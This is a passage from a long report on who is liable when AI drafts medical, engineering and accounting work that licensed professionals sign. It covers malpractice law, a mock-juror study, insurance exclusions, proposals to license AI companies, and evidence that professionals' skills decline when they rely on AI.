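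| Usual dose | No | Gives the usual dose | No |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Gives the usual dose | No |
| Unusual dose | No | Gives the unusual dose | Yes |

A doctor's liability depends on whether she departed from usual practice. If she kept to it, she is safe even if she ignored correct advice from the AI or followed wrong advice. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which protects patients from its odd mistakes but leaves some of its best advice unused.

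The table would change if following AI became usual practice. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI, and some of ACEC's interviewees expect lawyers to ask why a firm did not use AI to review its work. A precedent is the 1932 case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, in which a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could similarly hold an engineer liable for not running a cheap automated check that would have found a missing brace.

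### When the toolmaker can be sued

The company that made the tool often knows more than the signer about how it fails, but it is harder to sue, and a licensing agreement may protect it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A patient has no say in such an agreement and would probably never see it.

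Similar terms limit what professionals themselves can recover. M. A. Mortenson, a construction company, used a Timberline Software program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000 Washington's supreme court enforced a licence term that limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software, even though Mortenson said it had never agreed to the term. An engineer who seals a design with an undersized beam because of a faulty program might have to pay the building's owner in full and recover only a subscription fee from the software maker.

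Injured people can also sue under product liability, which makes manufacturers responsible for defective goods, in some cases without proof of carelessness. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, but that is beginning to change. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app. For medical devices, the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that full FDA approval generally protects the maker from lawsuits under state law over a device's design. Most image-reading software instead receives FDA clearance, which generally does not give that protection.

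Even with the right to sue, an injured patient may find it hard to prove the case. Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, says patients may be unable to learn how the product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or show that the AI caused the harm. The developer, the hospital and the doctor may also blame one another, or may have agreed among themselves who will pay. According to a slide deck on AI risk from NSO, which sells malpractice insurance to nurses, judges have little experience with such cases, and one error can spread to many patients. The number of patients could eventually help them, because people harmed by the same fault can share the cost of proving it.

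A European Union directive makes these claims easier. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, so a clause like the one in Alabama would not stop the claim. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not a company's purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Mortenson.

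A few toolmakers are responsible for their output under other rules. The IRS decided in 1985 that a tax software company could be liable as a preparer, and IDx voluntarily accepted liability for its eye test. Neither example helps someone using a general AI system whose supplier disclaims responsibility for professional advice.

### How jurors see a doctor who overruled the AI

Most malpractice claims settle, and lawyers base settlements on what they think a jury would do. To test how jurors might decide, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants read either that no AI was involved, that the AI had also missed the problem, or that the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had still called the scan normal. They then judged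 whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI made the radiologist look considerably worse, while an AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection. Telling some participants how often the AI's alarms were false reduced the share siding with the patient from 73 to 49 per cent in the brain-bleed case, but made much less difference in the lung-cancer case.

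The participants each read a short description online on their own, without hearing expert witnesses or debating the verdict with other jurors, so the percentages are weak evidence about real trials. The direction of the effect is still believable, and it gives doctors a bad incentive. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for a rare condition, and only five of the patients have it. A radiologist may be able to tell that most of the flags are false, but if she wrongly dismisses one, the AI's warning could be used against her in court. Sending all 100 patients for further tests is safer for her but worse for most of the 95 who don't have the condition.

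A defence lawyer would therefore want to put the AI's false-alarm rate in evidence, which is possible only if someone has measured it. If the supplier doesn't publish the rate, a doctor could not easily explain to a jury why ignoring the AI's warnings was reasonable.

### The AMA's test and the signer's responsibility

The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 guidance holds doctors responsible for harm even if the hospital supplied the AI, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at the firm, connected this with a 2016 federal law exempting software that only advises doctors from federal review. Congress saw no need to regulate such software, he said, because doctors still made the decisions and state boards already regulated doctors. On that reasoning, the exemption depends on the doctor actually making the decision.

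Doctors' representatives objected at once. In May 2024 Law360 reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, had "a little bit of an issue" with the guidance and thought responsibility should go to whoever was best placed to reduce the harm. The AMA developed that idea in a liability brief published on 29 October 2026. The brief would divide responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Developers would be responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

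Suppose a hospital installs software to move urgent brain scans to the front of the queue. The software ranks a scan with a bleed last, and the radiologist reads it six hours later and reports it correctly. She did not choose the software, could not see that the scan was urgent and could not have read it sooner, so under the AMA's test the hospital and the developer would be responsible for the delay. If the software had instead drafted a report calling the scan normal, and she had signed it with the images open, she would bear much of the responsibility, because she would have had the authority and the information to correct it.

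Many cases will fall in between. In the AMA's example, an AI bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to verify it. A court would have to find out whether the doctor could easily have opened the newer results or had no access to them. The test also does not settle how to divide the damages when the hospital had the authority and the developer had the information. Juries in many states can already split fault by percentages, so the AMA's proposal fits existing law better than a rule that the signer alone must pay.

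It also suits professions other than medicine. Under it, an engineer who chose the software, set the loads and could have refused to seal the work would bear nearly all the responsibility. A truss engineer who never sees the building's plans would bear less for a load that a factory technician put in the wrong place.

In November the AMA went further than the October test and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. A doctor can use a product exactly as intended and still sign an obviously wrong draft, so this protection could remove the reason to read carefully. The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in the broader version. Its argument is stronger where a hospital requires the AI, since the doctor can't use the usual remedy of switching it off. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors,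 health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the position this way: doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and harm when much of its development and use is out of their hands.

The AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance, because patients can't collect damages from a start-up with no money, and to disclose their products' limitations and performance, which doctors would need to judge a doubtful warning. Device makers are resisting some of the monitoring that would produce performance figures. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has urged the FDA to avoid checks after sale that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The AMA also objects to contract clauses that vendors use to pass their legal costs to customers, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. If hospitals keep signing those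 clauses, they might still have to pay even if a law assigned fault to the developer.

### What insurance covers

Professional negligence insurance traditionally covers careless services without mentioning the tools used. An engineer with an ordinary policy would therefore probably be covered if she sealed an AI-drafted design that contained a mistake. Insurers call this silent cover because they took on the risk without naming or pricing it.

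Some insurers began to exclude AI in 2025. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, which would remove cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to policies from January 2026. These exclusions apply to general liability, which covers accidents such as a visitor's fall, so they affect engineers and doctors less directly. Other insurers sell cover for AI that performs worse than its maker promised.

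If an engineer calculated a beam by hand but had AI write up the summary, an insurer with the broadest AI exclusion could argue that the claim arose from the use of AI. She might not even know that AI was used, if a junior colleague had used it. ACEC advises engineering firms to reassess their cover periodically as they use more AI. It would be sensible to do so before the next project, since these policies usually cover claims made while they are in force, which may be years after the engineer sealed the drawings.

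Insurance exclusions would also weaken the public's protection. A signature protects an injured person partly because an insurer can pay the claim. An engineer without cover may be just as accountable to her licensing board but unable to pay for the damage from a collapsed roof.

### Is the signer there to take the blame?

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* describes how the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the technological system and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to handle a situation they had practiced little because of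 automation.

A later case fits her description well. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, but Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on one person to watch an automated system for hours. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

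The objection does not fit everyone who signs a machine's work. Reddy and Borgers designed and profited from the processes they failed to supervise. At Hartford, the engineers had a tape measurement that contradicted the computer. Cigna's doctors are a harder case because they could have opened the files, but the company built a system that let them avoid doing so.

It fits best where the machine is nearly always right. In the earlier illustration with one error in a thousand, the reviewer caught only two errors in ten, and no amount of blame would have made her catch them all. Negligence law ought to clear her, since careful colleagues would have missed the same errors. But jurors already know the error was there, and the mock jurors were hard on a radiologist who had overruled a correct warning. If the court clears her and a licence agreement protects the developer, the injured person gets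 nothing. Shielding signers without making anyone else liable would make that outcome more common.

There is a good case for holding signers responsible anyway, because they are paid to take responsibility, they can refuse to sign, and they may be the only people who can stop a developer or employer in a hurry. But Aneha, the Japanese architect, said he would have lost clients if he had refused, and an employee who delays the firm's work by refusing risks her job. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that "you can't just hold the end user responsible", and he thinks American courts are coming to agree.

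Engineering's rules on responsible charge forbid engineers to seal work they lacked the authority to change. An engineer whose employer tells her to approve AI designs without altering them can cite that rule, and she has some leverage because her employer needs her seal. A radiologist whose hospital requires a particular triage program has no comparable rule to cite, and under the FSMB's guidance she remains responsible for the resulting care.

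## Can a company or an AI system hold the licence?

A radiologist can be responsible for software that her hospital chose and a developer built. Some people want the state to license the company behind the software, either alongside her or in her place. States already license many organisations, and the terms vary widely between the three professions.

### Permits for firms

Most states require an engineering firm to hold its own permit before offering services to the public. Under NCEES's model law, the firm must name a licensed engineer as its managing agent, and neither the firm nor its engineers can avoid responsibility by blaming the other. In 2019 Florida stopped issuing separate certificates to engineering firms but still required each firm to have a licensed engineer who qualifies it.

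Accounting also regulates who owns firms. Under the Uniform Accountancy Act, only a firm with a permit may issue audit reports. CPAs must hold a majority of the ownership and votes, any other owners must work in the firm, and another firm must review its audit work periodically. Since 2021, private equity investors have gotten around the ownership rule by buying a firm's tax and consulting business, while the CPAs keep a separate company that holds the permit, signs the audits and rents its staff from the investors' company. The rule still prevents investors from signing audits, but it does less to limit their influence over the CPAs who sign them.

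Many states forbid companies with lay owners to practise medicine. Under California's statute, corporations "shall have no professional rights, privileges, or powers". The usual reasons are that a company can't sit an examination and that its owners may put profit before patients. States make exceptions, most often for hospitals. Management companies also run many practices that a doctor owns on paper. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) strengthened its opposition to corporate practice, according to Memphis Medical News' *AMA Strengthens Opposition to Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2026). Its policy is that licensed physicians should own, govern and clinically control physician practices.

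Clinical laboratories are an exception that works fairly well. A company may own one if it holds a federal certificate and appoints a qualified director. If the government revokes the certificate, the owners and operators may not own or run any laboratory for two years. Regulators imposed this penalty on the blood-testing company Theranos in 2016.

Licensing a firm extends a regulator's authority to the people who set the deadlines and buy the software. If a company gave its engineers four minutes to review each design, a board could act against the company without proving which engineer had missed what. The firm also keeps its records and insurance after an engineer leaves. But a firm can judge a design only through the people who work for it, and they have more reason to refuse a bad one if their own licences are at risk.

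Revoking a big firm's licence also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in August 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, few of whom had worked on Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when hardly any of the firm was left.

### The Cicero Institute's model act

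The Cicero Institute's model state bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), is the most detailed proposal to license medical AI. Its second version came out on 17 August. The technology investor Joe Lonsdale founded the institute, which promotes state legislation.

The bill creates a new kind of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", and defines it as "a corporate or legal entity", so the company, not the software, holds the licence. The bill waives the ban on corporate practice to the extent needed for the company to hold its licence and charge for AI services, but keeps it for the work of human doctors.

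Whether a company needs the licence depends on how independently its software acts and how urgent the patient's condition is:

| Condition | Software gives information | Software advises | Software acts, and a clinician can intervene | Software acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No | No | Only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Yes |
| Chronic or non-critical | No | No | Yes | Yes |
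| Critical or time-sensitive | No | Only if it stands in for a clinician's judgement | Yes | Yes |

Utah's prescription renewals would move from the fourth column to the last once doctors stopped approving each one. Within their approved scope, services in either column could order tests and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances.

The director of the state's licensing agency has 30 days to report anything missing from an application, then 90 days to grant or refuse the licence, or 120 if the company's data collection needs an ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence, which lasts up to 90 days, by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. If a company applied on 1 January and the agency never replied, the application would count as complete on 31 January and the company could start treating patients on 1 May.

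The deadline stops an agency from shelving an application for years. But understaffed agencies are the most likely to miss it, and the company would then start work before anyone had examined its software. The threat of a perjury charge should deter a company from lying about its insurance, but it does little about a company that mistakenly believes its software is safe.

New licences are normally provisional for two years, though a company that clearly meets the benchmarks can apply to end this period early. Meanwhile, the director may limit the service to certain counties, cap the number of patients, or require doctors to confirm a set number of decisions.

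The limits on place and numbers do not apply to consenting patients whom a doctor refers and who meet any one of six conditions, including living in an area short of health professionals, having several chronic illnesses, and being unable to see a suitable clinician in reasonable time. Much of the rural United States is officially short of health professionals, so a cap of 500 patients might barely limit a company there. The exception also lets in some of the sickest patients while the state is still finding out whether the service is safe.

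A company can skip the provisional period if another state with similar rules has already given it an unrestricted licence. The director may refuse if the other state protects patients materially less, but would have to show that it does.

To earn a full licence, the service must do at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. That standard is fair, and stricter than the one Utah's AI office used, which compared the software with what hurried doctors actually do.

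The test is much harder to carry out. Suppose careful doctors make a dangerous mistake in one prescription renewal out of 1,000. By the rule used earlier for clean samples, the company would need about 3,000 renewals without a dangerous mistake to show that its software did no worse, and somebody would have to check each one well enough to notice a mistake. The director would also need to know the doctors' error rate, which hardly anyone has measured. The bill lets the director rely on outside accreditors, who might have the skills. But if the applicants choose and pay the accreditors, the accreditors would face the same temptation as Japan's building inspectors.

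Licensed companies must report their performance every year, and the director can suspend a licence if results get worse. They must also keep a copy of each version of their software for two years, so that an auditor can rerun a past decision. They need not keep parts they cannot access, so a company that sends patients' answers to another company's closed language model would have to keep its own instructions, but not the model that made the decision.

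Under the bill, a company needs a bond of at least $50,000 and malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for its number of patients. The bill's example is $1 million for each claim and $3 million in total. If one faulty update harmed 100 patients by $200,000 each, they would be owed $20 million, and a policy with those limits would cover 15% of it. Patients' compensation therefore depends heavily on how seriously the director takes the adjustment for scale.

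During the provisional period, the bill also caps damages for pain, suffering and similar losses at an amount each state would set. The cap doesn't cover medical costs or lost earnings, and it doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or worse. It would most affect people with no earnings to lose. If a retired woman went blind, the cap could apply to most of her compensation, while a 40-year-old surgeon with the same injury could still claim millions in lost income.

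Under the bill, a company whose software acts, with or without supervision, must appoint a licensed doctor as medical director to oversee the software's scope, safety procedures, quality checks and referrals to people. The appointment "does not, by itself, constitute the practice of medicine" in individual cases, and it does not make the doctor automatically liable for what the software does.

That is reasonable up to a point, because nobody can answer personally for a million consultations, and a laboratory director does not sign each potassium result. But the bill also forbids other boards from disciplining anyone for using or taking part in a licensed AI service. The medical board could still discipline a doctor for independent misconduct. However, a medical director who approved a careless safety procedure could argue that this was part of running a lawful service, and the bill's wording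 does not clearly settle whether the board could act.

The agency director would have sole authority over the companies, with advice from a new nine-member board. Four members must hold healthcare licences, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety. A rule that significantly restricts AI services needs six votes and evidence of a safety risk. Any four members can therefore block such a rule, so the four experts could do it on their own. A rule that loosens restrictions does not need six votes.

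The Cicero Institute wants this threshold because it fears that doctors would use safety rules to keep out competitors. The fear has some basis. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina board, made up mostly of dentists, that had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The bill guards against this but has no matching protection against a board that favours the companies.

### State and federal bills

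Legislators in Idaho and Iowa have considered bills of this kind, and the model text still names Idaho's licensing agency. No state appears to have licensed an AI service as a provider yet; Utah's pilots only waive existing rules.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in Congress in January 2025. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill went to a House committee, where the previous version had died, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

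The federal bill would require both approvals. Under Cicero's model act, a company could get a Class A licence for a service that does not rely on FDA clearance. The institute argues that the company provides a professional service, as a hospital does when its laboratory runs a test it developed itself, and does not sell a device. A federal court in Texas ruled in March 2025 that the FDA could not regulate such laboratory tests as devices, which gives the comparison some support. Software is a harder case because the 2016 exemption from FDA review covers software whose advice a professional can check independently, and an AI system that diagnoses patients by itself has no professional to do that. The model act does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a company could hold a valid state licence and still need the FDA's permission.

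### Licensing software as states license doctors

Several researchers, including Eric Bressman and Alon Bergman, have proposed licensing clinical AI in stages, much as states license doctors. The system would first pass knowledge tests, then work under supervision, and then practise more independently within a limited field, with continued review of its performance. The attraction is that regulators could judge the system by its performance without having to understand its inner workings. Supervisors already judge young doctors this way, giving them more freedom as they earn it.

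The comparison is imperfect. A doctor who passes a broad examination can usually handle related problems that were not on it, while a language model may pass and then fail on something no doctor would get wrong. The model may also have seen the questions in training. A doctor remains the same person after residency, but a supplier can replace the model overnight, so a staged licence would have to specify which changes send the software back a stage.

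Software also has advantages over a person as a candidate for a licence. A regulator could test one version on 10,000 old cases before anyone used it on a patient, which nobody could ask of a doctor. Once the developer fixes a mistake, every copy has the correction.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, would grant permission for each task separately. They describe five levels of autonomy, which can be illustrated with a patient who takes blood pressure tablets:

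| Level | What the software might do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Show the guideline on doses |
| A1 | Suggest a dose for this patient |
| A2 | Prepare the prescription for a doctor to approve |
| A3 | Send the prescription itself, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Manage the treatment over months and adapt its approach |

The important boundary is between A2 and A3, where a doctor stops approving each case. For each task, a document called an automation scope of practice would record what the software may do and under what conditions. A separate safety case would link that permission to evidence from where the software is used. If a condition failed, for example because recent blood results were missing, the hospital would withhold the action or move the software down a level. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, so a task could stay at A1 or A2 indefinitely.

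This would produce more paperwork than a single company licence, but it would let a hospital withdraw one risky permission and keep the rest. Liu and Liu propose it but have not tested whether different reviewers would assign a task to the same level.

### The AMA and the medical boards

The AMA published a framework for AI agents in October 2026, described in Bruce (2026), *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The framework would authorise an AI system to perform a defined function, but not to practise medicine. Under it, a hospital might let a system adjust insulin doses within set limits, but a doctor would still be in charge of the patient's diabetes care.

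In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, summarised in its article *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. In March, a resolution from one of the association's sections, *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), had proposed model laws against licensing AI "providers" and cited the Cicero Institute's bill.

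The two sides agree on more than this suggests. The Cicero act would not license software as a physician either, and both proposals would let software act within a limited scope once there was evidence that it worked. They disagree about who should be in charge. The AMA wants a doctor to keep overall responsibility, while the institute would make a company responsible, under an official who need not be a doctor. The AMA has an interest in the answer, because its members would lose work and income to licensed AI companies. It also makes a good argument that a system authorised for one function may not notice that the patient's real problem lies outside that function.

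In August, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) covered an article arguing that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. If he is right, an AI company that only performs diagnostic tests does not need a medical licence, and a medical board has no obvious power over it.

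The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) anticipated this problem in its 2024 guidance. It warned boards not to regulate matters outside their remit, but it also asked them to review their states' definitions of medical practice so that these would cover providers "human or otherwise", according to JD Supra. In May 2026 the federation set up a working group on AI, partly because more states were proposing programmes like Utah's (FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026)).

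On 8 December the federation called for tighter oversight of AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). It wants these tools to meet the standards that apply to doctors. A state that adopted the recommendations could hold the service to a doctor's standard of care without deciding whether the software should have a doctor's title.

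### Does a licence give the public anything to enforce?

The best argument for licensing the company is that patients already use unlicensed AI. In its policy brief, also titled *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the Cicero Institute points to months-long waits for specialists and to consumer health apps that nobody oversees. If a licensed company harmed a patient, the patient would have an insured party to sue. Under the model act, the company owes a professional duty to any patient who reasonably relies on its service, so a developer would find it harder to escape liability as the one in the Alabama heart-screening case did. However, a liability law could create that duty without a licence, and the AMA's October brief on liability proposes something similar.

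A licence is useful mainly if the state can take it away. The risk of losing her licence, and with it her livelihood, makes a doctor careful. Software has no livelihood to lose, and a company could in principle transfer the software to a new business under another name.

Experience with driverless cars suggests that suspension can still work. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service 14 months later. Suspension could hurt the company without shaming a driver because its whole business depended on the permit. The federal rule for laboratories also stops owners from starting again elsewhere. The Cicero act requires background checks on anyone who owns at least a tenth of the company, but has no comparable ban on owners whose company loses its licence.

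Suspending a licence gets harder as more people depend on the service. If an AI company renewed prescriptions for a third of a state's patients, the director would have to weigh the danger of its errors against the danger of leaving those patients without medicine. The bill requires the company to hand over all patient data within 72 hours if it closes, which helps only if enough doctors can take on the patients.

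Regulators would also have to find a fault before they could punish it. The volunteers on medical boards act mainly on complaints, and a patient who receives wrong advice may never know to complain. The Cicero act would pay for oversight from licence fees, but a small state with three applicants could not fund a team able to test the applicants' software. States could share a team, as they already share national examinations for doctors.

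### Engineering and accounting

Neither profession seems to have a comparable proposal. In accounting, a company needs no licence to sell automated bookkeeping or tax software, so a new licence would allow little that isn't already allowed. Audits do require a permit, but audit firms already hold one and could automate most of their work as long as CPAs owned a majority and a qualified person signed. An AI company with outside investors could not buy the firm that signs the audits, but it could copy the private equity arrangement and supply that firm with nearly everything else.

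An engineering version of the Cicero act would have to let a company issue designs without an engineer's seal, and the act's performance test would be almost useless for judging whether those designs were safe. If one in 10,000 small buildings designed by engineers suffers a serious structural failure within ten years, a company would need about 30,000 buildings to stand for ten years without such a failure to show that its software did no worse. When a two-year provisional licence ended, many of those buildings would still be under construction.

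## Where will competent signers come from?

If people keep signing designs, audits and diagnoses, some of them must be able to notice when a machine's draft is wrong. They have usually learned this by doing such work themselves, under supervision, before they could sign it, but AI now produces the first draft of much of that work.

New York, like most states, requires engineers to have at least four years of satisfactory work experience (statute text on FindLaw). Accountants need one year with a graduate degree or 30 extra credits, and two years with only a bachelor's degree (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*). Most states license doctors after a year or more of hospital training, though nearly all doctors finish a residency of three to seven years.

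Engineering boards require more than time on the job. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Work experience records*, applicants must have made "independent judgments and decisions" under supervision, for example about alternative methods. Under the Iowa Administrative Code (2025), the board asks applicants to describe a significant project and may interview their supervisors.

Both professions have come to depend more on this experience. AICPA and NASBA (2025) added the two-year route to their model act in May 2025, allowing candidates to replace 30 credits of study with a second year at work. Almost half of the jurisdictions had changed their rules by January 2026, according to Going Concern's *These Are the Ten States Where CPA Licensure Rules Changed* (2026). NASBA (2025) left each state to decide what that work should include. If AI reconciles the accounts and drafts the audit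 papers, the second year may teach candidates less than the classes it replaces.

In engineering, about 36 jurisdictions let candidates take the professional examination before they have the required experience, and an NCEES committee wants the model rules to make this the norm. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2022) wants supervised practice to come first, because it thinks the examination should test skills gained through that practice. When a candidate passes straight after university, the four years at work become the main evidence of practical judgement, so what the candidate did in those years matters more.

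### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens skill comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

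The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after clinics introduced it, excluding each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with AI available. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Allowing for chance, the fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the missed growths were probably less dangerous.

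*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The 13 doctors in the study did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The Norwegian figures count patients with a growth of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it arrived |
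|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegians seem to have kept some of their gain, but it almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three who had found the fewest growths at first did few of the examinations in the last stage, which raised the group's average.

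The Polish doctors did worse than before even with the AI on. An earlier trial found that this software raises detection by about a fifth, which would have lifted their detection rate from 28.4 per cent to about 34, but it was only 25.3. Either AI made them less careful even while using it, or something else had changed. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. Patients with fewer growths, or more hurried doctors, could explain part of the fall. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the study has no record of how long each examination took.

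Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary, because their doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have improved with practice over that time. A licensee who signs AI drafts every day is in the Polish doctors' position. She needs her skill while she is using AI, so it would help little if the skill returned only after she stopped.

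There is less evidence from outside medicine. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, so skills can be lost this way without it.

### Trainees who never learn the task

Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a surgeon, argued in The Guardian that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn it, but one who never learned may not (reported in 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026)). Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, miss some, and remember the ones they had missed. Now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly complete list. Rachael Bedard, a doctor who teaches, shares this worry about her students, though she thinks AI has improved her own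 work (The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026)).

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic supports them. Lenharo reports that the company gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 per cent and the other group scored 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, and finding errors is the skill a signer needs most. The experiment covered only one short task, and programmers don't need a licence, but junior engineers and accountants also learn by working through problems.

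AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* describes a trial with 45 first-year residents in China. One group studied from books and medical websites, another used only ChatGPT, and the third used ChatGPT and also spent an hour a week with a senior doctor who corrected its answers. The third group did best, but it was the only one with a teacher, so the trial may mainly show the value of teaching. Still, a senior who reviews a machine's mistakes with juniors teaches them to find errors, and these sessions took only an hour a week.

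Smaller studies have mixed results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a trial with 12 radiology residents in which those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. But in *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, trainee anaesthetists who practised with AI ultrasound were more confident without being significantly more successful, which is a concern if they will later sign.

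### Fewer junior jobs

Future signers need jobs to gain experience, and some large firms are cutting entry-level hiring. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that PwC planned to cut its entry-level hiring in the United States by about a third over three years. KPMG's British firm had already cut its yearly intake of graduates by about a third, from 1,399 in 2023 to 942 in 2024. AI is only one possible cause. The large firms were also moving work abroad and facing weaker demand for advice.

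The outlook for engineers was better. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that civil engineering jobs would grow by 5 per cent in the decade to 2034, faster than jobs overall. But the projection covers engineers of all ages, and a firm could employ more engineers while hiring fewer graduates. There seem to be no published figures on how many graduates working towards an engineering licence are hired.

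Suppose a firm hires 12 graduates a year and a quarter of them eventually become signers, which gives it three new signers a year. If it hires eight instead, it will get two, but it won't notice the difference for at least four years. Meanwhile it saves four salaries a year, and it can try to hire engineers its competitors trained. If every firm does this, there will be too few engineers to hire. ASCE (2026) says that employers have a professional responsibility to give graduates mentored experience, but its policy can't make firms hire them.

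A firm might need fewer signers if AI let each of them handle more work. In the MASAI trial, AI nearly halved radiologists' reading workload, mainly because most scans needed one reader instead of two. When only one engineer seals a design, there is no second reader to remove, so each signer could handle more designs only by spending less time on each.

### What the professions let go

Engineers have lost manual skills before without much harm. A slide rule gave about three significant figures and did not show where the decimal point went, so its user had to estimate the size of every answer. Pocket scientific calculators arrived in 1972, and within a few years hardly anyone used slide rules.

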